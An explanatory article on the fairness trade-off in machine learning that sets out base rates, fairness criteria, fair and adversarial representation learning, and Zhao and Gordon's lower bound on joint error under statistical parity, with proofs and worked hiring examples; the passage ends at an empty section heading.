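# The Lower Bound on Joint Error for Fair Representations When Groups Have Different Base Rates

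## What are base rates, fairness criteria and fair representations?

Fair representation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that transform data about people so that models built on the transformed data cannot tell demographic groups apart. A bank that uses such a model to decide on loans, for instance, may want it to approve the same share of men as of women. A group's base rate is the fraction of its members whose true outcome is positive. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier selects two groups at the same rate, its error rates in the two groups sum to at least the difference between the groups' base rates. This limit applies to all fair representation learning methods. In the journal version, Zhao and Gordon (2022) liken the result to an uncertainty principle.

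### Base rates

Each person in the data has features $X$ (education, job history and any other model inputs), a true outcome $Y$ and a group $A$. In the basic form of the theory, $Y$ and $A$ are each 0 or 1. A classifier uses $X$ to produce a prediction $\hat Y$, also 0 or 1, which someone then uses to make a decision. For example, an employer might interview the people with $\hat Y = 1$ and reject the others.

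Suppose 100 people from group 0 and 100 people from group 1 apply to this employer, and 60 applicants in group 0 and 30 in group 1 are qualified. The base rates are then 0.6 and 0.3, and the base-rate gap, the absolute difference between them, is 0.3. This example assumes the record of who is qualified is accurate. Gaps in real data can be of similar size. In the Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census that is a standard test in fairness research, Zhao and Gordon find that 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have a yearly income of 50,000 dollars or more, a gap of about 0.2.

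### Fairness criteria

The table gives the decisions of two classifiers on the 200 applicants. One makes fairly ordinary errors and the other makes none.

| Classifier and group | Qualified, selected | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, selected | Unqualified, rejected | Selection rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect, group 0 | 48 | 12 | 4 | 36 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Imperfect, group 1 | 24 | 6 | 7 | 63 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
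| Perfect, group 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Perfect, group 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0.30 | 0 |

The selection rate is the fraction of a group that the classifier labels positive. Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity or independence, requires equal selection rates in all groups. The imperfect classifier violates it because its selection rates are 0.52 and 0.31. The absolute difference between them, called the parity gap, is 0.21.

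Statistical parity ignores $Y$, so a careless or hostile employer can satisfy it without treating the groups alike. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a company that hires at the same rate from two groups, but diligently in one and carelessly in the other. In the running example, the employer could interview 40 qualified people from group 0 and 40 people drawn at random from group 1, of whom about 12 would be qualified. The selection rates are equal, but group 1 will look worse in hindsight, giving the employer a track record to cite against it.

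Separation, or equalized odds, requires the prediction to have the same distribution in each group among people with the same outcome. For a yes-or-no classifier, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The imperfect classifier satisfies separation because it selects 80% of the qualified applicants in both groups (48 of 60 and 24 of 30) and 10% of the unqualified ones (4 of 40 and 7 of 70). Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion that requires equal rates only among people with one of the two outcomes, usually the qualified.

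Accuracy parity means equal overall error rates in the groups. The imperfect classifier narrowly fails this criterion, with an error rate of 0.16 in group 0 and 0.13 in group 1. Its true and false positive rates are the same in both groups, but it errs more often on qualified people than on unqualified people, and group 0 has a higher base rate of qualified people. The sum of the two error rates, 0.29, is the joint error, the quantity in Zhao and Gordon's limit. It counts each group equally, whatever its size.

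Calibration applies to scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. A score is calibrated if, among people in any group who receive score $s$, a fraction $s$ have the positive outcome. For example, suppose a score takes only two values, 0.7 and 0.2. It assigns 0.7 to 80 people in group 0, of whom 56 are qualified, and to 20 people in group 1, of whom 14 are qualified. It assigns 0.2 to the other 20 people in group 0, of whom 4 are qualified, and to the other 80 in group 1, of whom 16 are qualified. Every fraction matches its score, so the score is calibrated, although high scores are four times as common in group 0. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that ordinary training often produces roughly calibrated scores without an explicit calibration requirement, provided the features carry enough information about the group.

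For a yes-or-no classifier, the nearest counterpart of calibration is that a positive prediction should be equally reliable in both groups. The imperfect classifier does poorly on this, since 92% of the people it selects from group 0 are qualified, compared with 77% in group 1. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, use invented parole figures to show that a difference in base rates is enough to cause such a gap. They start with a table for women in which half succeed on parole, then double the number of failures to get a table for men, changing only the base rate. The error rates among people who actually fail and among those who succeed stay at 40% for both sexes, but the share of predicted successes that turn out to be failures rises from 40% for women to 57% for men.

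A perfect classifier satisfies every one of the four criteria except statistical parity. It selects all of the qualified people and none of the unqualified in both groups, so separation holds. Its error rate is zero in both groups, so accuracy parity holds. Read as a score of 1 or 0, its output is calibrated, since everyone with a 1 is qualified and nobody with a 0 is. It violates statistical parity because it selects 60 people from group 0 and 30 from group 1, and its parity gap equals the base-rate gap.

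### Why deleting the group column is not enough

Removing $A$ from the data does little to help an employer equalize selection rates, for two reasons that are easy to confuse.

One problem with deleting the group column is that the other features usually reveal the group. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when they wrote. One such feature barely helps to identify a person's group, but a browsing history contains many. For example, if each of 100 independent, normally distributed features differs in mean between two equally large groups by a fifth of a standard deviation, the best guess from one feature identifies the group 54% of the time, and the best guess from all 100 does so 84% of the time. A model that would have used the deleted column can then reconstruct it from the remaining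 features. In the experiments in *iFair* (2018), logistic regression could still predict group membership fairly well on five datasets after the researchers masked the protected columns.

The other reason would apply even if nobody could guess anyone's group with confidence. If the features predict who is qualified, and a larger share of group 0 is qualified, then a good classifier selects a larger share of group 0. The perfect classifier in the table does this without access to $A$. Equalizing the selection rates therefore requires changing either the classifier or the data it reads.

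### Cleaning the data once

Fair representation learning intervenes in the data. A function $g$, the encoder, turns each person's features into a representation $Z = g(X)$, and later models see only $Z$. Zhao and Gordon write the arrangement as a chain,

$$X \xrightarrow{\;g\;} Z \xrightarrow{\;h\;} \hat Y,$$

where $h$ is whatever classifier someone builds on top. An ordinary classifier fits the same scheme if $g$ leaves the data as they are.

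The representation is group-invariant if $Z$ has the same distribution in every group. Every classifier that uses only $Z$ then satisfies statistical parity, even if its developers never considered fairness. A yes-or-no classifier outputs yes for some set of values of $Z$, and that set has the same probability in each group.

Zemel, Wu and colleagues introduced the approach in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), building on an earlier framework by Cynthia Dwork and others. They proposed that an impartial party, perhaps a regulator, construct the representation, and that commercial vendors use only that representation to build classifiers for their own purposes. They hoped such a "sanitized" representation could "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier", so that nobody would have to redo the fairness work for each new model. It is less certain whether one representation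 can serve every later task. Chouldechova and Roth cautioned in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) that a user with a more powerful model might recover the group from data that had seemed not to reveal it.

Zemel and colleagues' method assigns each person probabilistically to one of a fixed number of prototypes, which are points in the space of features. Closer prototypes get higher probabilities. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three quantities: how much the average prototype probabilities differ between the groups, how badly the prototypes reconstruct the original features, and how badly they predict the outcome. Without the last two terms, mapping everyone to the same point would minimize the sum, because that representation is group-invariant even though it carries no information about individuals.

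### Adversarial training

Prototypes are a rather coarse way to describe people. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced them with neural networks, and replaced the fixed measure of group difference with a network that learns to detect the group. The basic version consists of the encoder $g$, a predictor $h$ that predicts the label $Y$ from $Z$, and an adversary $a$ that predicts the group $A$ from $Z$.

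1. The encoder computes $Z = g(X)$ for a batch of people.
2. The predictor outputs a probability that $Y = 1$ and the adversary a probability that $A = 1$. Each output has a loss, $L_Y$ or $L_A$, which is large when the network gave the truth a low probability.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the predictor to lower $L_Y$ and the adversary to lower $L_A$, so both get better at their tasks.
4. It adjusts the encoder to lower $L_Y - \lambda L_A$. The encoder thus moves toward representations from which the outcome is easy to predict and the group is hard to guess.

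Over many rounds this approximates the solution of

$$\min_{g,\,h}\;\max_{a}\;\Big[\,L_Y\big(h(g(X)),Y\big)-\lambda\,L_A\big(a(g(X)),A\big)\Big].$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ (Zhao and Gordon write $\rho$) weights the adversary's loss. At $\lambda = 0$, the adversary has no effect on the encoder. As $\lambda$ grows, the encoder loses more information about the outcome as it removes information about the group. Edwards and Storkey also include an optional term for reconstructing $X$, which helps if people want to reuse the representation for other tasks.

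Edwards and Storkey alternate between updating the adversary and updating the rest of the model, and they offer no guarantee that this process converges. The adversary gives the encoder a weak training signal if it is too good and an uninformative one if it is too poor. They sometimes got better results by pausing updates to the adversary while its accuracy was above a threshold such as 90%, and pausing updates to the encoder while the adversary's accuracy was below a threshold such as 60%.

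The choice of people shown to the adversary also affects which fairness criterion the training aims at. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, observe that an adversary that sees people with both outcomes pushes the encoder toward statistical parity. If the adversary sees only people with a positive outcome, the encoder has to hide the group only among those people, so training aims at equal opportunity instead. Their results on the Adult data broadly followed this pattern. They also found that an adversary trained on equal numbers of men and women had a much stronger and steadier effect than one trained on the skewed population. In most cases, 500 examples with known gender, 1.5% of the training data, were enough to change the fairness measures noticeably.

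Besides adversaries, researchers have since used techniques such as variational autoencoders and many variants of optimal transport to learn fair representations, according to *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024). These techniques bring the groups' distributions together in quite different ways, but they all need some notion of how far apart the distributions are.

### Total variation distance

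Total variation distance is the most convenient measure of difference between distributions for the lower bound on joint error. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

Suppose an encoder reduces each applicant to one of three bands. In group 0, 40 people land in the high band, 35 in the middle and 25 in the low one. In group 1 the numbers are 25, 25 and 50. The event "high band" has probability 0.40 in group 0 and 0.25 in group 1, a difference of 0.15. The event "high or middle band" does better, with 0.75 against 0.50, and no other event gives a larger difference. The total variation distance is therefore 0.25. (Half the sum of the absolute differences, here (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.25)/2, always gives the same number.)

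That 0.25 is also the largest parity gap that any classifier can have if it sees only the bands. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses this fact to connect the total variation distance to adversarial training. The adversary's score is the sum of the fractions of each group that it identifies correctly, minus 1. The best adversary in the example guesses group 0 for the high and middle bands and group 1 for the low band, which scores 0.75 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.25, equal to the total variation distance. Any classifier can serve as an adversary if its selections are treated as guesses that a person belongs to the group it selects more often. Its score then equals its parity gap, so no classifier can have a parity gap above the best adversary's score. A weaker adversary's score doesn't guarantee this limit, which is why Madras and colleagues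 want the adversary used in training to be as strong as possible.

When a quantity can only be 0 or 1, the total variation distance between its distributions in two groups is the difference between the groups' probabilities of a 1. This distance is the base-rate gap (0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3) for the applicants' true outcomes and the parity gap for a classifier's decisions.

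## Why must a classifier with equal selection rates make errors when base rates differ?

When base rates differ, a perfect classifier has unequal selection rates. Equalizing them means rejecting qualified people, selecting unqualified people, or both. Zhao and Gordon's theorem gives the minimum error this requires.

### The theorem and its proof

For group $a$, write $p_a$ for the base rate, $q_a$ for the selection rate and $e_a$ for the error rate. The theorem states that if $q_0 = q_1$, then

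$$e_0 + e_1 \;\ge\; |p_0 - p_1|.$$

The joint error is at least the base-rate gap. At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half the gap, because if both groups' error rates were lower, they would sum to less than the gap.

The proof starts inside a single group. Let $m_a$ be the fraction of group $a$ who are qualified but rejected, and $f_a$ the fraction who are unqualified but selected. The error rate is $m_a + f_a$. To get from the base rate to the selection rate, subtract the qualified people the classifier misses and add the unqualified people it selects, so $q_a = p_a - m_a + f_a$. Hence

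$$|p_a - q_a| \;=\; |m_a - f_a| \;\le\; m_a + f_a \;=\; e_a.$$

A group's error rate is therefore at least the distance between its base rate and its selection rate. (Zhao and Gordon write the left-hand side as the total variation distance between the group's true outcomes and its predictions, which is the same number for yes-or-no quantities.)

The second step compares the groups. Under statistical parity they share one selection rate, $q$. By the triangle inequality, going from $p_0$ to $p_1$ by way of $q$ is never shorter than going directly:

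$$|p_0 - p_1| \;\le\; |p_0 - q| + |q - p_1| \;\le\; e_0 + e_1.$$

That completes the proof.

In the running example, the base rates are 0.6 and 0.3, so any classifier with equal selection rates has a joint error of at least 0.3, and at least one group has an error rate of at least 0.15. Suppose the employer selects 45 of the 100 applicants in each group. Group 0 has 60 qualified applicants, so at least 15 of them are rejected. Group 1 has only 30, so at least 15 of the people selected from it are unqualified. If the employer selects 60 from each group instead, there might be no errors in group 0, but at least 30 of the people selected from group 1 are unqualified. If the employer selects 30 from each, at least 30 qualified people in group 0 are rejected. Selecting the same number from each group leads to at least 30 errors in total if that number is between 30 and 60, and more if it is outside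 that range. For example, selecting 20 from each leads to at least 40 errors in group 0 and 10 in group 1.

So the employer can choose which group bears the errors and what kind they are, but can't get the total below 30. With a high common selection rate, the employer hires unqualified people from the group with the lower base rate, and with a low one, it turns away qualified people from the group with the higher base rate. The theorem weights both kinds of error equally, although an applicant or an employer might not.

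If the base rates are equal, the bound is 0 and imposes no constraint. If everyone in one group is qualified and nobody in the other is, the bound is 1. A classifier that selects everyone attains it, because it errs on everyone in the unqualified group and no one in the other, for a joint error of 1. Zhao and Gordon use this case to show that no larger bound could hold in general. Classifiers can also attain the bound at less extreme base rates, if the qualified people can be identified well enough from the data.

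### Why better models cannot avoid the bound

The proof uses only base rates, selection rates and error rates. It doesn't involve the features, the encoder $g$, the classifier $h$ or the training procedure, so the bound also applies to classifiers built without fair representation learning.

Most prediction errors occur because applicants' records are thin, the model had too few examples to learn from, or the model is too simple for the pattern in the data. Each of these problems can be remedied, at least in principle. But even an employer with an infallible list of all the qualified applicants would have to depart from it in at least 30 cases to satisfy statistical parity. A larger network or a longer training run can at best bring a model closer to that list, so neither can reduce the number of errors below 30 under statistical parity.

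Giving the classifier each applicant's group doesn't help either, because the argument doesn't depend on withholding that information. Randomizing doesn't help because if the employer tosses a coin for some applicants, $m_a$, $f_a$ and $q_a$ become probabilities and the same equations hold. The bound also applies to a hiring committee that uses no software.

The inequality also holds exactly on any finite set of people, because the proof amounts to counting them. If a classifier selects the same share of men and women in a test set, its joint error on that set is at least the set's own base-rate gap, with no allowance needed for sampling error. A reported result below the bound must contain a mistake, such as computing the error rates and the base rates from different labels.

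The theorem does take the labels for granted. An "error" is any disagreement with $Y$, whatever $Y$ records and however somebody measured it.

### Joint error and overall error

The bound applies to the sum of the groups' error rates, and the error rate in the whole population can be lower than the bound. If group 1 makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the population, the overall error is $(1-\alpha)e_0 + \alpha e_1$, which can be much smaller than the joint error $e_0 + e_1$.

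Suppose 900 people from group 0 and 100 from group 1 apply, with base rates of 0.6 and 0.3 as before. An employer who selects 60% of each group might make no mistakes in group 0 and 30 in group 1. The joint error is 0.3, but the overall error is only 3%, since 30 of the 1,000 applicants received the wrong decision. Someone who saw only the overall figure would not know that the error rate in group 1 was 30%. Zhao and Gordon give this as a reason to count the groups equally.

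Statistical parity does imply a floor for overall error as well. Each group's error rate carries a weight of at least the smaller group's share of the population, so

$$(1-\alpha)e_0 + \alpha e_1 \;\ge\; \min(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,|p_0 - p_1|.$$

This gives 0.03 for the 1,000 applicants and 0.15 when the groups are equally large. In the Adult data, 32.7% of the people are women and the base-rate gap is 0.197, so the lower bound is 0.197 for joint error and about 0.064 for overall error.

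With a perfect list of who is qualified, every common selection rate between 0.3 and 0.6 gives the same joint error, but overall error is lowest when the common rate equals the larger group's base rate, because all the mistakes then fall on the smaller group. A developer who imposes statistical parity and otherwise minimizes overall error, as ordinary training does, therefore has a reason to concentrate the errors in the smaller group.

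### Approximately equal selection rates

Few trained classifiers have exactly equal selection rates. If the rates are $q_0$ and $q_1$, the route from $p_0$ to $p_1$ has a third leg:

$$|p_0-p_1| \;\le\; |p_0-q_0| + |q_0-q_1| + |q_1-p_1| \;\le\; e_0 + |q_0-q_1| + e_1.$$

Rearranging gives

$$e_0 + e_1 \;\ge\; |p_0-p_1| - |q_0-q_1|,$$

so joint error is at least the base-rate gap minus the parity gap. Each percentage point of parity gap that a developer removes raises the floor by one percentage point. For a perfect classifier, the two gaps are equal and the floor is 0.

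Some legal and regulatory standards tolerate a difference in selection rates, and the inequality shows how much that tolerance lowers the floor on joint error. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) mentions the 80 percent rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which compares the ratio of two groups' selection rates with 0.8. An employer in the running example who selects 60 people from group 0 could satisfy the rule by selecting 48 from group 1. The parity gap is then 0.12, and the floor falls from 0.3 to 0.18. No other choice that meets the rule allows a lower joint error.

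The earlier imperfect classifier shows how loose the inequality can be. Its selection rates are 0.52 and 0.31, so the floor is 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09, but its joint error is 0.29. The remaining 0.20 comes from mistakes that cancel in the selection rate. In group 0, the classifier rejects 12 qualified people and selects 4 unqualified ones, so the selection rate is only 8 points below the base rate even though 16 people received the wrong decision. In group 1, it rejects 6 qualified people and selects 7 unqualified ones, so the selection rate is only 1 point above the base rate. In general, a group's error rate exceeds $|p_a-q_a|$ by twice the smaller of $m_a$ and $f_a$. A classifier can reach the floor only if all the mistakes within each group go in the same direction.

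A large parity gap does not guarantee small errors either. Zhao and Gordon call their inequality a necessary condition and leave a sufficient one to future work. For example, a classifier could select 30% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, the reverse of the base rates. Its parity gap of 0.3 lowers the bound to 0, yet each group's selection rate is 0.3 away from its base rate, so the joint error is at least 0.6. The bound is too low because the inequality uses only the size of the parity gap, not its sign. Keeping the sign gives a stronger bound, $e_0+e_1 \ge |(p_0-p_1)-(q_0-q_1)|$, which equals 0.6 in this example.

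### From classifiers to representations

Whoever builds a representation usually doesn't know what classifiers others will build on it, so they can't measure the classifiers' parity gaps. A bound for a representation therefore has to hold for every classifier built on it.

The link is the data-processing inequality, according to which processing data can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. The parity gap of a classifier that reads only $Z$ is the groups' difference in probability for a single event, that $Z$ takes a value the classifier selects, so it can't exceed the total variation distance. A classifier that randomizes is an average of classifiers that don't, and an average can't exceed the maximum. Writing $Z_a$ for the distribution of the representation in group $a$, this gives

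$$e_0 + e_1 \;\ge\; |p_0-p_1| - d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z_0, Z_1).$$

If the representation is group-invariant, the distance is 0 and the bound reduces to the original theorem. Otherwise, the lower bound on joint error falls by at most the distance, which measures how much information about the group remains in the representation. The bound holds for any distance, but it is uninformative when the distance exceeds the base-rate gap, because the right-hand side is then negative.

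For the earlier encoder with three bands, the distance is 0.25, so every classifier that reads only the bands has a joint error of at least 0.05. This bound is weak, but knowing a particular classifier's parity gap or selection rates can give a stronger one. If the employer selects only the high band, the parity gap is 0.15, which raises the bound to 0.15. If one also knows that the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.25, the first step of the proof gives an error of at least 0.20 for group 0 and 0.05 for group 1, or 0.25 in total. The representation bound is lower because it must hold for every classifier that reads the bands, including the one with the largest parity gap.

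The bound also requires that later models use only $Z$ as input. If a vendor combines $Z$ with an applicant's name or postcode, the classifier may have a parity gap well above $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z_0,Z_1)$, and its joint error may fall below the bound computed from $Z$. The version of the bound that uses the classifier's own parity gap still applies, because it doesn't depend on where the predictions come from.

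### The Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger bounds

When the representations are as far apart as the outcomes, the total variation bound is 0, but this does not guarantee that an error-free classifier exists.

In one example, nobody in group 0 is qualified and 30% of group 1 is. The representation is a single bit, equal to 1 for 35% of group 0 and 65% of group 1. The base-rate gap and the total variation distance are both 0.3, so the bound is 0. But no classifier that reads only the bit can be perfect. A perfect classifier would select 30% of group 1 and nobody from group 0. Both values of the bit occur in both groups, so any such classifier that selects people from group 1 will also select some from group 0.

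Total variation distance can't register this, because the difference between 0 and 0.3 is the same as the difference between 0.35 and 0.65. Two other measures can. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = (P+Q)/2$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the squared Hellinger distance are

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_z P(z)\log_2\frac{P(z)}{M(z)}+\tfrac12\sum_z Q(z)\log_2\frac{Q(z)}{M(z)},$$

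$$H^2(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_z\Big(\sqrt{P(z)}-\sqrt{Q(z)}\Big)^2 .$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence and the squared Hellinger distance both lie between 0 and 1 and obey the data-processing inequality. Their square roots, $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ and $H$, satisfy the triangle inequality, so the same kind of proof works for both. Let $Y_a$ and $\hat Y_a$ be the distributions of outcomes and predictions in group $a$. The proof for Jensen-Shannon is as follows.

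1. By the triangle inequality, $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_0,Y_1)$ is at most $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_0,\hat Y_0)+d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\hat Y_0,\hat Y_1)+d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\hat Y_1,Y_1)$.
2. By the data-processing inequality, the middle term is at most $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_0,Z_1)$.
3. The Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds the total variation distance, and the first step of the original proof showed that the total variation distance between a group's outcomes and predictions is at most $e_a$. Each outer term is therefore at most $\sqrt{e_a}$.
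4. Together these give $\sqrt{e_0}+\sqrt{e_1}\ge d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_0,Y_1)-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_0,Z_1)$. Since $(\sqrt{e_0}+\sqrt{e_1})^2\le 2(e_0+e_1)$, squaring both sides yields

$$e_0+e_1\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_0,Y_1)-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_0,Z_1)\Big)^2 .$$

The Hellinger bound has the same form, with $H$ in place of $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$. Each version assumes that the groups' representations are no further apart than their outcomes, as measured by the distance in that version. Without this assumption, the difference in step 4 could be negative. The inequality would then be trivially true, but squaring it would produce a positive "bound" that doesn't follow from it.

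The table shows the three bounds for the single-bit example. The last column gives the bound for the same outcomes if the representation were group-invariant.

| Measure | Distance between outcomes | Distance between representations | Bound on joint error | Bound if invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.411 | 0.257 | 0.012 | 0.085 |
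| Hellinger | 0.404 | 0.215 | 0.018 | 0.082 |

The Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger bounds are small, but they rule out a perfect classifier. They can stay positive when the total variation bound is negative. For example, if the bit equals 1 for 33% of group 0 and 67% of group 1, the total variation bound is −0.04 and the Jensen-Shannon bound is about 0.007.

All of these figures are far below 0.3, the lowest joint error that a classifier reading only the bit can achieve in this example. An employer gets that error by rejecting everyone. Selecting the people with a 1 is worse, because it errs on 35% of group 0 alone. The formulas use only how far apart the groups are, not how well the representation predicts who is qualified. With an invariant representation, total variation always gives the largest of the three bounds, as Zhao and Gordon note. The other two are useful mainly when the total variation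 distance is close to or exceeds the base-rate gap.

*Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2019), a paper on privacy, gives a related bound. It has $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z_0,Z_1)}$ where the formula above has $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_0,Z_1)$, and it requires the total variation distance to be at most $D_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_0,Y_1)$. Whenever that condition holds, a little algebra shows that the plain total variation bound is at least as strong. The benefit of Jensen-Shannon comes from applying it directly to the representations. In the single-bit example, their Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.257, while the square root of their total variation distance is 0.548.

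### What an adversary's accuracy reveals

Using any of these bounds requires knowing how far apart the groups' representations are. For a three-band encoder, this takes a few subtractions. For a neural network with hundreds of outputs, researchers can't list the probabilities, so they train an adversary to guess the group and measure how well it guesses.

The usual measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the fractions of each group that the adversary identifies correctly. Madras and colleagues' score is the sum of the same two fractions minus 1, and its highest possible value is the total variation distance. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore $(1+d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z_0,Z_1))/2$. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, state that the distance is at most $\alpha$ if and only if the best balanced accuracy is at most $1/2+\alpha/2$. McNamara and colleagues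 had the same relation in terms of error, with every decision's parity gap at most 1 minus twice the lowest balanced error rate. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) show in *Fair Normalizing Flows* that the optimal adversary guesses the group in which $z$ is more probable. In the three-band example, its balanced accuracy is 0.625.

A classifier's selections can also be used to guess which group a person belongs to. In the running example, guessing group 0 for everyone the perfect classifier selects and group 1 for everyone else is right for 60% of group 0 and 70% of group 1, a balanced accuracy of 0.65. Any representation that allows error-free hiring must therefore let an adversary guess the group at least that well. If the best adversary scores less than 0.65, the representation bound is positive, and it reaches its maximum of 0.3 when the best adversary does no better than chance.

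Plain accuracy can't replace balanced accuracy when one group is much larger. Suppose 90% of the applicants in the three-band example come from group 0. Even in the low band, most people then belong to group 0, so the most accurate strategy is to guess group 0 for everyone. This is right 90% of the time with or without the representation, so plain accuracy doesn't show that the bands reveal anything about group membership, even though the total variation distance is still 0.25. To find that distance, the adversary has to guess group 1 whenever the probability of group 1 in a band exceeds 10%, the group's share of the population, as it does in the low band.

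The formula $(1+d_{\mathrm{TV}})/2$ gives the balanced accuracy of the best possible adversary of any form, so the accuracy of any actual adversary gives only a lower bound on the distance. If an adversary reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.8, the distance is at least 0.6. If it reaches only 0.5, the representation may be group-invariant, or the adversary may be too small, badly trained or unsuited to the pattern. McNamara and colleagues warn that a data user who cares only about predictive performance may have an incentive to choose a weak adversary, because it makes the representation look fair.

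Balunović and colleagues tested this on the Adult data. They trained representations with three adversarial methods, including Madras and colleagues' LAFTR, then attacked each representation with an adversary from outside the family used in training. This adversary was either a larger network or one that first applied simple preprocessing. The last column gives the smallest total variation distance consistent with the outside adversary's accuracy, assuming the accuracies weight the groups equally.

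| Method | Accuracy on income | Adversary from the training family | Adversary from outside it | Distance at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% | 0.70 |
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% | 0.69 |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.4% | none | 59.6% | 0.19 |

MaxEnt-ARL's own adversary did no better than chance, which would suggest an invariant representation and a joint error of at least the Adult base-rate gap of about 0.2. But an outside adversary showed that the total variation distance is at least 0.70, so the bound imposes no minimum error. A weak adversary thus makes the floor on joint error look higher than it is. If a classifier's joint error falls below a floor computed from an adversary's score, the likely explanation is a weak adversary rather than a flaw in the theorem.

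An adversary can fail for reasons other than limited size. In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021), a new classifier with the same architecture as the training adversary could recover the group from Adversarial Forgetting and MaxEnt-ARL representations of the Adult data. The paper suggests that such methods may hide the information from one adversary without removing it. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions became steadily less correlated with the protected attributes during training, yet a logistic regression fitted afterwards still recovered a considerable amount of information about them. Logistic regression is a very simple model, so a lack of capacity can hardly be the full explanation in that case.

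The choice of attacker also matters for methods without adversarial training. *LEACE* erases whatever a linear classifier could use to detect an attribute. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) applied it to image-model embeddings of medical scans and measured how well attackers could still detect the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For two of the models, a combined attacker that sometimes fell back on logistic regression scored 0.67 and 0.65, while a neural network alone scored 0.72 and 0.73.

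A synthetic example by Balunović and colleagues shows that adversarial training can leave group information in a representation even when removing it would not reduce accuracy. In their data, half of each group has a positive label, so the base-rate gap is 0 and so is the lower bound on joint error. Reversing the sign of every feature in one group gives both groups the same distribution and still allows essentially perfect prediction. Across 100 random seeds, adversarial training was unstable and rarely found a representation from which the adversary could predict group membership no better than chance.

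Balunović and colleagues compute the optimal adversary directly instead of searching for one. An ordinary encoder can send many inputs to the same $z$, which makes the probability of $z$ intractable to compute. They use a separate invertible encoder for each group, called a normalizing flow, so that they can trace each $z$ back to one input per group and compare how probable those inputs are. On the Adult data, they calculated that no adversary could exceed 61.1%, and the strongest attack they tried reached 59.6%. The calculation relies on estimates of how the original features are distributed in each group, so the limit is only as accurate as those estimates. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) applied the same method to Adult data and got a limit of 0.55 on balanced accuracy, which its trained adversary reached.

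Even with the optimal adversary, one has to estimate its success from a sample. By Balunović and colleagues' formula, about 3,500 people from each group are enough to ensure, with 95% probability, that the true distance is no more than 0.05 above the estimate. These people should not come from the training data, because overfitting can make the estimate too low, as Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. They train an adversary on one part of the data, use another part to compute an upper confidence limit on its parity gap, and reject the representation if the limit is too high. Their proof assumes an optimal adversary, which they approximate in practice by ordinary training. The confidence limit accounts for sampling error but not for patterns the adversary missed, and a larger sample would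 not correct for those.

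## What is the smallest error that equal selection rates allow?

In the running example, every classifier with equal selection rates has a joint error of at least 0.3. Whether any such classifier can reach 0.3 depends on how much the applicants' data reveal about who is qualified.

### When the data determine the outcome

Suppose the records determine who is qualified. The Bayes classifier, the most accurate classifier possible without a fairness constraint, then makes no errors. In the journal version of their paper, Zhao and Gordon show that the lower bound is tight by turning the groups' Bayes classifiers into a randomized classifier that satisfies statistical parity. With a common selection rate of 0.45, the randomized classifier reverses each of the Bayes classifier's acceptances in group 0 with probability 1/4 and each of its rejections in group 1 with probability 3/14. On average it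 makes 15 errors in each group, so the joint error is exactly 0.3.

The same construction works for any common rate $q$ between the two base rates. If $p_0 > p_1$, the classifier reverses acceptances in group 0 with probability $(p_0-q)/p_0$ and rejections in group 1 with probability $(q-p_1)/(1-p_1)$. The error rates are then $p_0-q$ and $q-p_1$, which sum to $p_0-p_1$ for every such $q$.

These are averages, so if the employer tosses a separate coin for each applicant, the selection rates in two groups of 100 will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The employer can avoid this by drawing lots to choose exactly 15 decisions to overturn in each group.

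Overall error does depend on $q$, and is lowest when $q$ equals the larger group's base rate, as in the earlier example with 900 applicants from group 0 and 100 from group 1.

### More than two groups or outcomes

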